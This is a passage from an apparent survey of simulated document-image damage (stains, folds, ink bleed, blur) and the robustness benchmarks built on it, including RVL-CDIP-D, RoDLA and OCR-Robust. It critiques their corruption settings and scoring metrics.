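| Fold lines | Strong lines with a local dip in brightness | 2 folds, dip of 31 | 2 folds, dip of 40 |
| Ink bleed | Widen the strokes and blend towards dark grey | Size 2 pixels, blend up to 42% | Size 3 pixels, blend up to 60% |
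| Paper ageing | A warm yellow tint over the page | Opacity 0.24 | Opacity 0.30 |

Even at full strength, a stain leaves 64% of the contrast between ink and paper. Raising the strength from 0.7 to 1.0 affects the operations unequally. It increases the blend in ink bleed by 43%, the opacity of a stain by 33% and the dip of a fold by 29%, while the number of folds stays at two. If a model loses more accuracy from the stronger ink bleed than from the stronger folds, part of the reason may be that the ink bleed increased more.

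The effect of a setting given in pixels also depends on the image's resolution. Three pixels are about 14% of the size of 10-point type at 150 dots per inch, the resolution of ShabbyPages, but only 7% at 300. The same ink bleed could close the gap in an "e" at the lower resolution but barely thicken the letter at the higher one. Groleau and colleagues plan to make Augraphy handle different resolutions better.

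Severity levels can also fail to describe individual pages. *PreP-OCR* (2025), which presents a system for restoring images of historical documents before OCR, defines four levels of simulated damage, with at most one stain at the first level, three at the second and five at the third and fourth. The ranges for stains, noise and blur all start at zero, so a page at the fourth level can by chance have fewer stains than one at the first. The levels therefore only describe averages over many pages.

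*UniFinEval* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a test of financial question answering, also simulates stains by overlaying masks on the page. The masks vary in shape and transparency and represent ink smudges, coffee or mould. The paper does not give transparency values, so the damage is hard to reproduce or compare with PureDocBench's. According to the paper, the masks partly hide text or the relationships between accounts to test whether a model can recover incomplete information. This goes beyond corruption in the strict sense, because a model may be able to work out a stained subtotal from the other figures, and a correct answer then reflects arithmetic as well as reading.

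*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) simulates general ageing. It contains 16,375 short texts, mostly sentences, in 158 writing systems, each as a clean and a degraded image. The degraded images combine textured paper, spread and worn ink, geometric distortion, lower resolution and JPEG compression. Comparing the two versions measures their combined effect, whereas a tester could score each kind of damage separately with UniFinEval, which has categories for stains, creases, perspective, curvature and noise. The clean images in GlotOCR Bench also have a slight random rotation, so they aren't a completely undamaged baseline. Since each image contains only a short text, the test can't show how a crease or a stain affects the layout of a page.

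### Drawn folds and bent pages

The PureDocBench recipe simulates fold lines and wrinkles only by shading the page, so every letter keeps its shape and position. If the brightness dip of 40 is on the usual scale of 0 to 255, white paper at the bottom of the fold darkens to 215 while black ink stays black. A model that reads such a page as accurately as a clean one has shown that it can handle a grey line, which is easier than reading a folded sheet.

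Yang and colleagues describe their creases as linear highlights or shadows that may break or misalign strokes. Unlike a shadow, a highlight can erase part of the text it crosses. The faint white lines in the Los Alamos archive were of this kind.

To bend the page, a program has to move its pixels. For each point of the damaged image it looks up a slightly different point on the flat page:

$$I'(x,y)=I\bigl(x+\Delta x(x,y),\;y+\Delta y(x,y)\bigr)$$

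For a vertical fold at $x_0$, a simple choice is $\Delta x=0$ and $\Delta y=s\cdot\max(0,\,1-|x-x_0|/w)$. With $s=12$ and $w=200$, each line of text starts to rise 200 pixels before the fold, is 12 pixels too high at the fold and returns to its original height 200 pixels after it. Augraphy's Folding and BookBinding effects both move pixels. BookBinding curves the lines of text the way they curve near the spine of a book.

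PureDocBench's generator also includes a page warp. In its folded-receipt scenario, the three most heavily weighted operations are fold lines, page warp and wrinkles. A fold looks convincing only if the bend and the shadow are in the same place. If the program places them independently, the text may bend in one spot while the shadow falls across flat text elsewhere.

Simple formulas like these make smooth, regular folds, but real paper also has dents, tears and uneven waves. Kieu, Journet and colleagues, in *Semi-synthetic Document Image Generation Using Texture Mapping on Scanned 3D Document Shapes*, therefore took their shapes from real pages. They looked through 20 old books, chose four pages that together had almost all the kinds of deformation they wanted, and measured them with a laser scanner accurate to 60 micrometres. The scanner produces a mesh, a surface made of small triangles.

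To put a new page image on the mesh, the program has to know which point of the flat page belongs at each corner of each triangle. It cuts the mesh with a series of parallel planes. Each cut gives a wavy line through points $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_k$, which the program pulls straight without changing the distances between neighbouring points, so that the position of a point on the flat page is

$$u_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\lVert S_{i+1}-S_i\rVert$$

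This works because paper bends easily but hardly stretches. Where the sheet rises 3 mm over a horizontal distance of 10 mm, that distance holds 10.4 mm of paper, so the letters look about 4% narrower from above. After covering the mesh, the program adds a light source that brightens one side of each bump and darkens the other, so the shading always matches the bend.

Kieu and colleagues used the method, together with their earlier model of damaged characters, to turn 1,000 images of handwritten music into 6,000 damaged ones for a 2013 contest in removing staff lines. They compared the results with real pages by eye and wrote that the method still needed formal validation of the kind Li, Lopresti and colleagues had carried out in 1996. The number of scanned pages also limits the variety of shapes. All four came from old books, whose pages bend differently from an invoice folded in three to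 fit an envelope. Several of the same researchers developed DocCreator, a program for simulating historical documents that also supports 3D meshes, and Groleau and colleagues planned to add something similar to Augraphy.

### What is missing from simulated water damage

Besides running ink, buckled paper and tide lines (dark rims where drying water has deposited dirt and dye), a soaking can cause mould if the paper stays damp. The tools in this section can imitate parts of this:

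| Part of the damage | Nearest simulated effect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tide line | PureDocBench's blurred ellipses | The dark rim |
| Running ink | Ink bleed in Augraphy and PureDocBench | A direction of flow, and dry areas where the ink stays sharp |
| Buckling | PureDocBench's page warp; the meshes of Kieu and colleagues | Waves that follow the wet area |
| Mould | UniFinEval's stain masks; brown age spots in PureDocBench's archive pages | Growth concentrated where the paper was damp |

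The blurred ellipse is darkest in the middle and fades towards the edge, whereas a tide line has a dark, sharp rim that a document model is more likely to mistake for a ruled line. Augraphy's Watermark effect does not simulate tide lines either, since it imitates the faint design that a papermaker puts into a sheet.

None of the descriptions of Augraphy (as of 2022), PureDocBench, UniFinEval and GlotOCR Bench includes a dedicated effect for water damage. A user could switch on stains, ink bleed and warping together, but the program would place them independently, so the ink might run where the paper is dry. A better simulator would derive all three effects from one map of the wet area. The stain's rim would follow the edge of the map, the ink would run only inside it, and the paper would buckle most where it had been wettest. Until someone builds and checks such a simulator, a good score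 on simulated stains is weak evidence that a model can read water-damaged pages. Running ink is the greatest concern, because it changes the shapes of the letters.

### Ground truth on a bent page

A tester who moves the words on a page also has to move their bounding boxes, and the difficulty depends on the kind of distortion.

Rotation and perspective are easy to handle. A change of perspective moves every point by the same formula,

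$$x'=\frac{h_{11}x+h_{12}y+h_{13}}{h_{31}x+h_{32}y+h_{33}},\qquad y'=\frac{h_{21}x+h_{22}y+h_{23}}{h_{31}x+h_{32}y+h_{33}}$$

and keeps straight lines straight. The program therefore only has to move the four corners of a box and join them up again. The new box is exact but no longer upright. If a word is 200 pixels wide and 30 high, a rotation of 3 degrees means that the smallest upright box around it is 36% larger than the word's own box. For a line of text 1,000 pixels wide, it is 2.7 times as large. Boxes around single words therefore survive a small rotation much better than boxes around lines.

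*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula. It tests whether a system can extract particular values from business documents and, where people have verified the true positions, show where on the page it found them. A position counts as correct if the value is right and the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half, using the same overlap measure as in layout detection. For 38 of the 370 documents, the researchers made damaged copies with the same correct values. They rotated the pages slightly, shifted the perspective and applied one recipe from a fixed library, which includes photocopying, faxing, phone capture, ageing, dust and low resolution. Only the rotation and perspective shift require new box coordinates, because changes in brightness and colour don't move the boxes.

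The researchers left out creases, book curvature and elastic stretching because they could not write a formula for the effect on a word box. This keeps the ground truth exact but omits one of the most common things that happen to paper. The omission isn't strictly necessary, because a program that bends a page already has a rule for moving every pixel. It can apply the same rule to a mask that covers one word, then draw a new box around the result. The box would be accurate to about a pixel, which is ample when the scoring requires an overlap of only one half. Kieu and colleagues note that their method can calculate exactly where each pixel of the flat page ends up.

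ShabbyPages has no folds either, for a different reason. Groleau and colleagues left out Folding and BookBinding because they wanted to score cleaned images by comparing them with the originals pixel by pixel, and a shift of even a few pixels would spoil the comparison. Transcription tests don't have this problem. Anyone using the ShabbyPages pipeline or the ExtractBench recipes to test OCR should add the folds back, because they were left out for reasons unrelated to OCR.

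Stains can also make the ground truth wrong by hiding text. *WeVisDoc* (2026), on an end-to-end document model, sensibly keeps a damaged training page's original transcript only if all the content to be learned stays visible and readable. The limits on severity depend on symbol size, stroke thickness in formulas and line width in tables, since a stain that is harmless on a headline can completely cover a decimal point.

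### The order of effects, and how to repeat them

The order in which a program applies its effects can determine whether a stain appears. Suppose the program adds a stain that darkens the paper to a gray level of 206 and lightens the ink to 43, then imitates a fax machine by turning everything above 128 white and everything else black. The stain disappears and the text is perfectly sharp. If the program applies the fax effect first, the stain stays. Both sequences happen in real offices.

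PureDocBench's generator applies its stages in a fixed order: printing, paper, capture and digital processing. *WeVisDoc* groups compatible effects by the route a document has taken, so a photograph of a photocopy gets paper and ink effects, then copier effects, then camera effects. *PreP-OCR* applies its operations in random order and notes in its appendix that different orders can give substantially different results. Random order suits *PreP-OCR* because it adds variety to training data, but in a test it adds variation that the severity level doesn't describe.

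Adding up the losses from separate effects doesn't predict the loss from combining them. *Lights, Camera, Action! A Framework to Improve NLP Accuracy over OCR documents* (2021) reports OCR results for Genalog, a tool that applies a sequence of effects to generated pages. Word accuracy was 95.4% on clean pages. Heavy bleed-through from the other side of the sheet was the most harmful single effect, lowering accuracy to 73.5%. The losses from six heavy effects, tested one at a time, add up to 53 percentage points, but all the effects together lowered accuracy by only 26. One likely reason is that several effects ruin the same words, which are counted only once when the effects are combined. A tester who wants to measure the harm from stains therefore has to test them alone or compare the full mixture with and without them.

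That comparison only works if everything else stays the same, including the position of every speck. Simulators get their random choices from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Zhang and colleagues record the recipe and seed for each damaged document so that anyone can recreate it byte for byte. PureDocBench saves a settings file for each image and a list that links every damaged page to its clean original. It is best to keep both kinds of record, along with the finished images. You can't tell from a seed alone how many stains a page has, and the same seed may produce a different page if a software update changes the order in which the program draws random numbers.

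## RVL-CDIP-D and RoDLA: the ImageNet-C method applied to page classification and layout

ImageNet-C tests models trained only on clean images against a fixed set of corruptions at increasing levels of severity. In 2022 one group applied this method to classifiers that identify the type of a page, and in 2024 another applied it to detectors that draw boxes around paragraphs, tables and figures. Neither test requires a model to read text. The models from both studies are now old, but researchers still score new layout detectors on the 2024 test.

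### RVL-CDIP-D: damaged pages for classifiers

RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 greyscale page images in 16 classes, such as letter, invoice and résumé, from an archive that US tobacco companies had to release after lawsuits. Saifullah, Siddiqui and colleagues (2022), in *Are Deep Models Robust against Real Distortions?*, applied 21 distortions at five severity levels to all 40,000 test pages, producing the 4.2 million images of RVL-CDIP-D. They also made a smaller set, Tobacco3482-D, from 3,482 pages of the same archive. Software produced all the distortions, although the paper's title calls them real.

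Ten of the distortions have counterparts among the 15 in ImageNet-C. Saifullah and colleagues left out snow, frost, fog, impulse noise and frosted glass, and added eleven others:

| Group | Shared with ImageNet-C | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot | Fibrous, multiscale |
| Blur | Defocus, motion, zoom | Gaussian, binary, noisy binary |
| Digital | Brightness, contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression | None |
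| Geometric | Elastic stretching | Affine (shift, rotation and shear), scale |
| Document-specific | None | Surface distortion, random distortion, blotches, threshold |

Fibrous and multiscale noise imitate worn or textured paper. The two binary blurs and random distortion imitate ink that spreads, smudges or bleeds through. Surface distortion bends the page like curled paper, blotches add or erase blobs of ink, and thresholding imitates text that has degraded with age. The paper doesn't give the settings for the five levels, so readers have to check the released code to find out how strong "level 3" is.

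The researchers tested eight image-only classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, two versions of EfficientNet and two vision transformers. AlexNet was again the reference for the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on the original pages, 91.0% and 90.4%, but their mCEs were 65 and 94. The gap between them was widest on multiscale noise, where VGG-16 misclassified about 25% of pages and ResNet-50 about 72%. EfficientNet-B4 had the best mCE on RVL-CDIP-D, at 56, and VGG-16 had the best on Tobacco3482-D, at 49. The vision transformers did about as badly as AlexNet.

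AlexNet's own error rates are the simplest guide to which distortions do harm. It misclassified 12.1% of the original pages, 45% of those with multiscale noise, 37% with altered contrast and 29% with fibrous noise. Rotating, shifting or rescaling the page raised the error to 25%, motion blur to 24% and blotches to 23%. Pixelation, JPEG compression, surface distortion and random distortion had almost no effect, probably because such classifiers shrink a page to a few hundred pixels on each side. Most of the text is already illegible at that size, so fine damage to the letters makes little difference to classification, although it could ruin a transcript.

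The published table omits Gaussian blur and noisy binary blur, which seem to have been among the harder distortions. AlexNet's error averaged 21.7% over the whole benchmark but 20.6% over the 19 distortions in the table, so the missing two must have averaged roughly 32%.

Saifullah and colleagues also report that the relative decline of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet was 300 to 450% of AlexNet's. This exaggerates the difference, because the relative mCE divides a model's rise in error on each distortion by AlexNet's, and some distortions hardly affected AlexNet. On Tobacco3482-D, for example, Gaussian noise raised AlexNet's error by about 1 point and ResNet-50's by about 9. That ratio counts far more in the average than the ratio for multiscale noise, which raised the errors by 34 and 76 points.

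### Problems in the original pages

The undamaged pages of RVL-CDIP are a poor baseline. Many already contain noise from old scanners, according to *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* (2022), so the test adds simulated damage on top of physical damage. The labels are also unreliable. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages and found that about 10.5% had the wrong label. EfficientNet-B4's error on the original pages was only 7.4%, so it must have learned to reproduce some of the wrong labels.

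Two of their other findings matter for the robustness scores. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, so a classifier may recognise a damaged page because it has seen a clean copy. Also, 92% of the pages carry an identification code from the litigation, and a classifier given only features of these codes is right 69% of the time. If blur makes the codes harder to use, accuracy may fall even though the type of document is still obvious.

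Larson and Leach also tested classifiers on documents from other sources, where image-only models lost 14 to 28 points of accuracy. The 21 distortions lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 9.6 points on average. For someone sorting invoices from a present-day office, the change of source may therefore matter more than the damage.

The best reported accuracy on the original test pages is now 98.8%, from a model that uses text and layout as well as the image. Saifullah's group later built an image-only classifier, *DocXClassifier*, that reached 94.17%. Little is known about how well newer classifiers handle damage, because researchers seldom test them on a second dataset. Of 34 papers that Larson and Leach surveyed, 23 used only RVL-CDIP to test classification.

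### How RoDLA damages a page

*RoDLA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for layout detection and a detector, also called RoDLA. The benchmark contains damaged versions of three page collections, named PubLayNet-P, DocLayNet-P and M6Doc-P. PubLayNet has more than 360,000 pages of biomedical articles, with five types of region. M6Doc has 9,080 pages of books, newspapers, test papers and other documents, with 74 types of region.

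Chen and colleagues' figure of almost 450,000 images for the benchmark is the number of pages in the three source collections, including those used for training. The test portions have 20,449 pages in the splits that later researchers use. Damaging each of these pages in every way the benchmark defines would give about 736,000 images.

There are 12 perturbations in five groups, each at three levels:

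| Group | Perturbation | Settings at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Rotation | Up to 5°, 5–10°, 10–15° | 58.3 |
| Spatial | Warping | Elastic stretching, smoothness factor 0.2, 0.06, 0.04 | 22.0 |
| Spatial | Keystoning | Perspective shift, corner factor 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 34.5 |
| Content | Watermark | Overlaid text, opacity 20%, 60%, 100% | 9.1 |
| Content | Background | 1, 3, 5 random photographs behind the text | 26.7 |
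| Inconsistency | Illumination | Shadow or glare of increasing strength | 10.7 |
| Inconsistency | Ink bleeding | Thicker strokes, kernel size 3, 7, 11 | 8.9 |
| Inconsistency | Ink holdout | Thinner strokes, kernel size 3, 7, 11 | 15.6 |
| Blur | Defocus | Gaussian blur, kernel size 1, 3, 5 | 8.1 |
| Blur | Vibration | Motion blur, kernel size 3, 9, 15 | 16.3 |
| Noise | Speckle | Light and dark blobs, density 1, 3, 5 per 10,000 | 24.3 |
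| Noise | Texture | 300, 900, 1,500 paper fibres | 40.6 |

The last column is the Mean Perturbation Effect, the benchmark's own measure of how strong each perturbation is. Chen and colleagues say they set the levels using this measure, two measures of image similarity and the performance of a detector. They don't give target values, and the levels are not matched across perturbations. Judging by the published scores, level 1 of rotation has an effect of about 39, more than the average for any other perturbation except texture.

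The settings also explain some of the weak effects. To simulate ink bleeding, the program enlarges the page tenfold, thickens the strokes and shrinks the page again, so even the largest kernel, 11 pixels wide, thickens a stroke by only about one pixel of the original image. Good results on ink bleeding show that a detector tolerates slightly bold type, but they are little evidence of how it would handle ink that has run in water.

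### Mean Perturbation Effect and Mean Robustness Degradation

Measuring a perturbation's difficulty with a single reference model, as the mCE does with AlexNet, can be misleading. Faster R-CNN, an older detector, reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 20.3 on PubLayNet-P pages with 300 fibres and 29.8 on pages with 1,500, so using it as the only reference would rate the heaviest texture as the easiest.

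Chen and colleagues therefore combine a reference detector with measures computed from the images alone. At each severity level $s$ of a perturbation $p$, the Mean Perturbation Effect is the average of three numbers:

$$\mathrm{mPE}_{s,p}=\frac{a_{s,p}+b_{s,p}+D^{\mathrm{ref}}_{s,p}}{3}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are each 100 minus an image-similarity score, so they are 0 when the damaged image is identical to the original. $D$ is 100 minus the mAP of a reference detector, Faster R-CNN, on the damaged pages. Averaging over the three levels gives the figures in the table of perturbations. The two similarity scores are MS-SSIM and CW-SSIM, both standard image measures. MS-SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales, but it is too sensitive to rotation and barely changes when a watermark is added. CW-SSIM compares local patterns and is little affected by shifts, but it does not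 properly measure the severity of defocus. Combining the three measures is meant to offset the faults of each.

The general formula in the paper would divide the sum by two here, but the published scores fit a division by three.

The robustness of model $g$ under perturbation $p$ is then

$$\mathrm{RD}_p=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{D^{g}_{s,p}}{\mathrm{mPE}_{s,p}}$$

expressed as a percentage. The Mean Robustness Degradation (mRD) averages this over the 12 perturbations, and lower is better.

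For level 1 rotation on DocLayNet-P, Faster R-CNN has an mAP of 37.6, so its $D$ is 62.4. The two image measures, inferred from the published scores, add up to about 83.6, so the mPE is (62.4 + 83.6) / 3, or about 48.7. The RoDLA detector has an mAP of 49.6, so its $D$ is 50.4, and 50.4 / 48.7 gives a score of about 104. Its scores at levels 2 and 3 are 112 and 119, and its average for rotation is 112, compared with 124 for Faster R-CNN.

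A model can score above 100 even when its performance has not fallen, although Chen and colleagues interpret such a score as a sign that performance has fallen more than expected. In their own data, defocus at level 1 leaves the images almost unchanged, and RoDLA's mAP on DocLayNet-P is 81.5, slightly above its 80.5 on clean pages. Its score for this defocus is 200, far worse than the 119 it receives for the steepest rotation, which cuts its mAP to 4.3.

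This happens because $D$ includes the errors a detector makes on clean pages. If a perturbation leaves the page unchanged, both image measures are 0 and the mPE is a third of Faster R-CNN's ordinary error. Faster R-CNN then scores 300, and a detector with two-thirds of its error scores 200. mRD can still rank detectors because they all have the same denominators, but it gives most weight to the mildest damage. An error under faint defocus counts almost nine times as much as one under steep rotation, so a detector can get a good mRD largely by being accurate on pages that are nearly clean.

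Subtracting the clean error, as relative mCE does, would bring back the tiny denominators that inflated ResNet-50's score. The paper's P-Avg, the plain average of mAP over all 36 combinations of perturbation and level, is easier to interpret. It is best read alongside the clean mAP and the results for each perturbation.

### Results in 2024 and 2026

Newer results on these sets exist. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *DocLayout-YOLO*, tested a fast detector that they had pretrained on a million synthetic page layouts. The table compares it with three detectors from the 2024 study on PubLayNet-P. DiT is a network that its developers pretrained on the tobacco archive from which RVL-CDIP comes. All figures are mAP, averaged over the three levels:

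| Condition | Faster R-CNN | DiT | RoDLA | DocLayout-YOLO-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.2 | 94.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Rotation | 44.2 | 31.9 | 31.6 | 21.2 |
| Warping | 75.3 | 86.5 | 79.3 | 85.7 |
| Keystoning | 74.3 | 82.2 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| Watermark | 78.9 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 97.4 |
| Background | 53.2 | 79.6 | 61.6 | 96.4 |
| Illumination | 81.4 | 87.2 | 91.6 | 97.5 |
| Ink bleeding | 82.7 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 97.2 |
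| Ink holdout | 80.2 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Defocus | 80.6 | 93.8 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Vibration | 63.2 | 71.3 | 67.7 | 76.3 |
| Speckle | 55.7 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 89.3 |
| Texture | 24.3 | 41.8 | 0.3 | 95.9 |
| P-Avg | 66.2 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 85.8 |

In the 2024 tests, noise disrupted layout detection most. RoDLA averaged about 30 on the two kinds of noise, 64 on spatial changes and 92 on changes to light and ink. It was the most accurate detector on clean pages, but DiT was more robust, with a better P-Avg and a better mRD (96 against RoDLA's 116). Chen and colleagues attribute DiT's resistance to texture and speckle to its pretraining on documents. On DocLayNet-P, however, RoDLA had the better P-Avg, at 65.6 against DiT's 52.1.

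RoDLA's changes for robustness help only a little. They add attention and pooling layers to an existing detector, DINO, and are meant to stop the network from concentrating on damaged spots. DINO with the same backbone already had a P-Avg of 69.0, one point below RoDLA's. The paper also reports that RoDLA leads the detector SwinDocSegmenter by 147 points of mRD on DocLayNet-P. That lead depends on an mRD of 282.7 for SwinDocSegmenter, which is probably a misprint, because its scores at the separate levels average about 183. Using that average, the lead would be under 50 points.

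DocLayout-YOLO-X is far ahead of all of these on PubLayNet-P, but much of its improvement over its base model comes from a single perturbation. Zhao and colleagues compare it with that model, the general-purpose detector YOLOv12-X, which has a P-Avg of 76.7. Texture accounts for about three-quarters of the nine-point improvement, with mAP rising from 13.2 to 95.9. On M6Doc-P the two detectors are almost equal, at 68.0 and 67.7. A P-Avg on one collection is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

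Rotation is the one perturbation on which the newest detector in the table does worst. Its attention mechanism works along the rows and columns of the page, which may be a handicap when the lines of text are tilted. But some of the loss comes from the way mAP treats tilted regions. Suppose a paragraph is 1,000 pixels wide and 300 high, and the program rotates the page by 10°. The upright box that encloses the paragraph grows to 1,037 by 469 pixels. A detector that centres a box of the old size on the paragraph gets an overlap of only 0.62, which passes three of the ten thresholds in mAP. If it did this for every region, it would score about 30 despite finding them all.

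Software can straighten a page before a detector processes it. Chen and colleagues tried this with DocTr, which raised Faster R-CNN's mAP on the most steeply rotated PubLayNet-P pages from 20.6 to 49.6. On mildly warped pages, however, mAP fell from 79.7 to 18.9, and some of their examples show DocTr adding new distortions. The paper doesn't explain whether they moved the true boxes to fit the straightened page. If they didn't, even a perfect correction would lower mAP.

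### Do the perturbations resemble real damage?

Chen and colleagues describe all 12 perturbations as realistic and say they derived the settings from faults seen in scans and photographs. They support this by citing earlier work on document degradation and showing sample images. They did not compare their pages with real damaged pages, either by pixels or by the errors that detectors make on them. Saifullah and colleagues made no such comparison either.

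Some of the perturbations are plausible, since scanned pages are often a few degrees askew and phone photographs have perspective distortion and uneven light. Others are much less typical of office documents. The background perturbation places random ImageNet photographs behind the text, whereas designers normally choose backgrounds that keep the text legible. The texture perturbation imitates archival paper by covering the page with hundreds of fibres. It strongly affects P-Avg, yet a company that processes modern invoices may never see such a page. Neither benchmark has a dedicated effect for creases, coffee stains or water damage.

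Creases also show a weakness in judging severity by how much an image changes. In *How Do Document Parsers Break?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged 1,000 pages in controlled ways and ran two pipelines on them. With MinerU, one of the two, erasing about 0.1% of the page lowered question-answering accuracy from 63.5% to 63.1%, while damage of about the same area aimed at the page's structure lowered it to 56.2%. A thin mark can make a pipeline skip a whole line of text. Whole-image similarity measures, like the two in RoDLA's mPE, would probably rate a narrow crease as mild even if it had that effect.

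RoDLA concedes that its benchmark covers only some of the damage found in practice, that three severity levels may be too coarse, and that mPE should include more image measures and more detectors. It also recommends testing with people before anyone deploys a detector.

The RoDLA paper also acknowledges that its benchmark applies one perturbation at a time, while real pages usually have several faults. In a small experiment on M6Doc-P that combined warping, a watermark, uneven light and defocus, RoDLA's mAP fell from 70.0 on clean pages to 50.8, a loss of 19 points. When the same four perturbations were tested separately, their losses, averaged over the three severity levels, added up to about 11 points. The Genalog result was the opposite, with combined effects doing less harm than the sum of the separate ones. The RoDLA paper doesn't state the severity of the combined damage, so the size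 of the difference is uncertain, but a detector that tolerates each fault alone may still fail on a page that has all of them.

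## OCR-Robust: choosing corruptions that tell models apart

RVL-CDIP-D and the RoDLA benchmark both include perturbations that hardly affect any model. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) instead uses a pilot study to find corruptions that distinguish between models, and builds the OCR-Robust benchmark from five of them. Its task is also harder than classifying pages or drawing boxes on them, because the model has to read text in an image and reason about it.

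### The questions and the models

OCR-Robust has 812 samples, each an image with a question and a correct answer. The text set (OCR1.0 in the paper) has 482 samples, covering documents, receipts, advertisements, street scenes, screenshots, handwriting and maths problems. The chart set (OCR2.0) has 150 charts, 100 tables and 80 geometry diagrams. A typical question asks for the total on a receipt or the percentage increase between two years on a chart.

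For 312 of the text samples, one of three VLMs wrote the question and the answer, and people checked both. GPT-5.2, one of the three, is also being tested, which may favour it slightly. A program compares each tested model's answer with the correct one, and GPT-4o decides whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. The researchers reviewed 367 of GPT-4o's decisions by hand and agreed with 99% of them.

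OCR-Robust tested 16 VLMs and two pipelines in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracts the text and a language model answers from that text alone. In a separate check, GPT-5.4 answered about 17% of the questions correctly without seeing the image. Damage to the image can't affect answers that don't depend on it, so these questions make every model look a little more robust than it is.

### From 18 candidates to five

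The pilot tested six VLMs, four of them from the Qwen family, on 100 questions from another test set. Of the 18 candidate corruptions, 14 also appear in ImageNet-C. The other four are colour shift, glare, moiré and slight rotation. The list did not include folds, stains or faded ink, so the pilot could not have selected them.

To compare corruptions fairly, Cheng and colleagues matched their strength using LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which runs two images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. Identical images have a distance of 0. For each corruption, a program searched for settings that produced distances of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 from the original image. At each of these four severity levels, different corruptions, such as fog and blur, changed the image by about the same amount.

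LPIPS, like the image metrics in the RoDLA benchmark, does not measure how much text is lost. That is acceptable in the pilot, which was meant to find the corruptions that do the most harm for a given visible change.

The researchers then calculated three numbers for each corruption. Let $r_{m,s}$ be the retention of model $m$ at severity $s$. With six models and four levels,

$$\mathrm{MRD}=\frac{1}{24}\sum_{m,s}(1-r_{m,s})$$

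$$\mathrm{SEP}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{s}\frac{1}{15}\sum_{i<j}|r_{i,s}-r_{j,s}|$$

$$\mathrm{MON}=1-\frac{1}{18}\sum_{m}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\mathbf{1}[r_{m,s+1}>r_{m,s}]$$

Mean relative drop (MRD) is the average share of accuracy that the models lose. Separability (SEP) is the average difference in retention across all 15 pairs of models. If three models retain 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 of their accuracy, the differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the separability is 0.2. Monotonicity (MON) is the share of steps up in severity at which accuracy does not rise.

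To check how stable the selection was, the researchers repeated it 1,000 times, each time using 100 questions drawn at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed. The last column below shows how often each corruption made the final five.

| Corruption | MRD | SEP | MON | Outcome | Selected in reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 0.461 | 0.295 | 0.722 | Excluded | – |
| Glass blur | 0.445 | 0.258 | 0.667 | Chosen | 85.6% |
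| Elastic stretching | 0.310 | 0.211 | 0.889 | Chosen | 98.4% |
| Motion blur | 0.292 | 0.313 | 0.611 | Chosen | 72.2% |
| Defocus | 0.269 | 0.207 | 0.778 | Dropped | 28.7% |
| Colour shift | 0.230 | 0.112 | 0.833 | Chosen | 44.2% |
| Snow | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.778 | Chosen | 85.8% |
| Slight rotation | 0.142 | 0.087 | 0.611 | Dropped | 2.2% |
| Glare | 0.116 | 0.165 | 0.722 | Dropped | 6.9% |
| Moiré | 0.047 | 0.131 | 0.722 | Dropped | 2.2% |
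| Frost | 0.020 | 0.174 | 0.722 | Dropped | 1.8% |

Of the candidate corruptions not shown, zoom blur did about as much harm as colour shift, and the three kinds of noise did less harm than slight rotation.

The five corruptions were chosen for variety as well as separability. Colour shift was included to represent colour damage, although its separability was one of the lowest in the pilot. Snow was chosen over defocus, which had almost the same scores and a larger effect, because the set already had two kinds of blur and no weather. The paper gives no formula for weighing the three numbers against variety, and it says that other sets of five could serve as well.

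Some of the measured separability is also chance. If no model did better on frosted images than on clean ones, frost's separability could be at most twice its mean relative drop, or 0.040. It was 0.174, so some models must have answered more questions correctly with frost. Frost doesn't make text easier to read, so the likely cause is a few answers changing at random, which has a large effect in a sample of 100. The stability check varied the questions but not the models, so it can't show whether six other models would have led to the same choice.

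### Why pixelation was left out

Pixelation had the largest effect and the second-highest separability. Cheng and colleagues excluded it because, even at moderate severity, it made characters unrecognisable and the questions effectively unanswerable. Excluding such images is sound in principle, because a model can only guess when the image no longer contains the answer. But the paper reports no test of whether people could still read the pixelated text, or the glass-blurred text, which had almost the same effect but was kept.

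A later experiment in the same paper makes the exclusion of pixelation look less clear-cut. It tested GPT-5.1 on the text set with pairs of corruptions at medium severity, including pixelation. The published figures imply that pixelation alone lowered the model's accuracy by about 2.7 points, from 61.6%, and that glass blur alone did not lower it. The pixelated text was evidently still legible at those settings. Whether pixelation destroys text depends on the size of the blocks relative to the letters, so a milder version could have stayed in the benchmark.

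The pairs also add to the conflicting evidence on combined damage. Pixelation and snow together lowered the score by 12.7 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate losses, whereas colour shift and elastic stretching together lowered it by less than the sum of theirs. So the same model can show both patterns, depending on which faults are combined.

### Average retention, worst-case retention and the composite index

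The final benchmark applies each of the five corruptions at three fixed levels, which makes 15 conditions. Motion blur, for instance, smears the image over 5, 6 or 7 pixels. Let $A$ be accuracy on clean images in per cent and $A_{c,s}$ accuracy under corruption $c$ at level $s$. The three scores are

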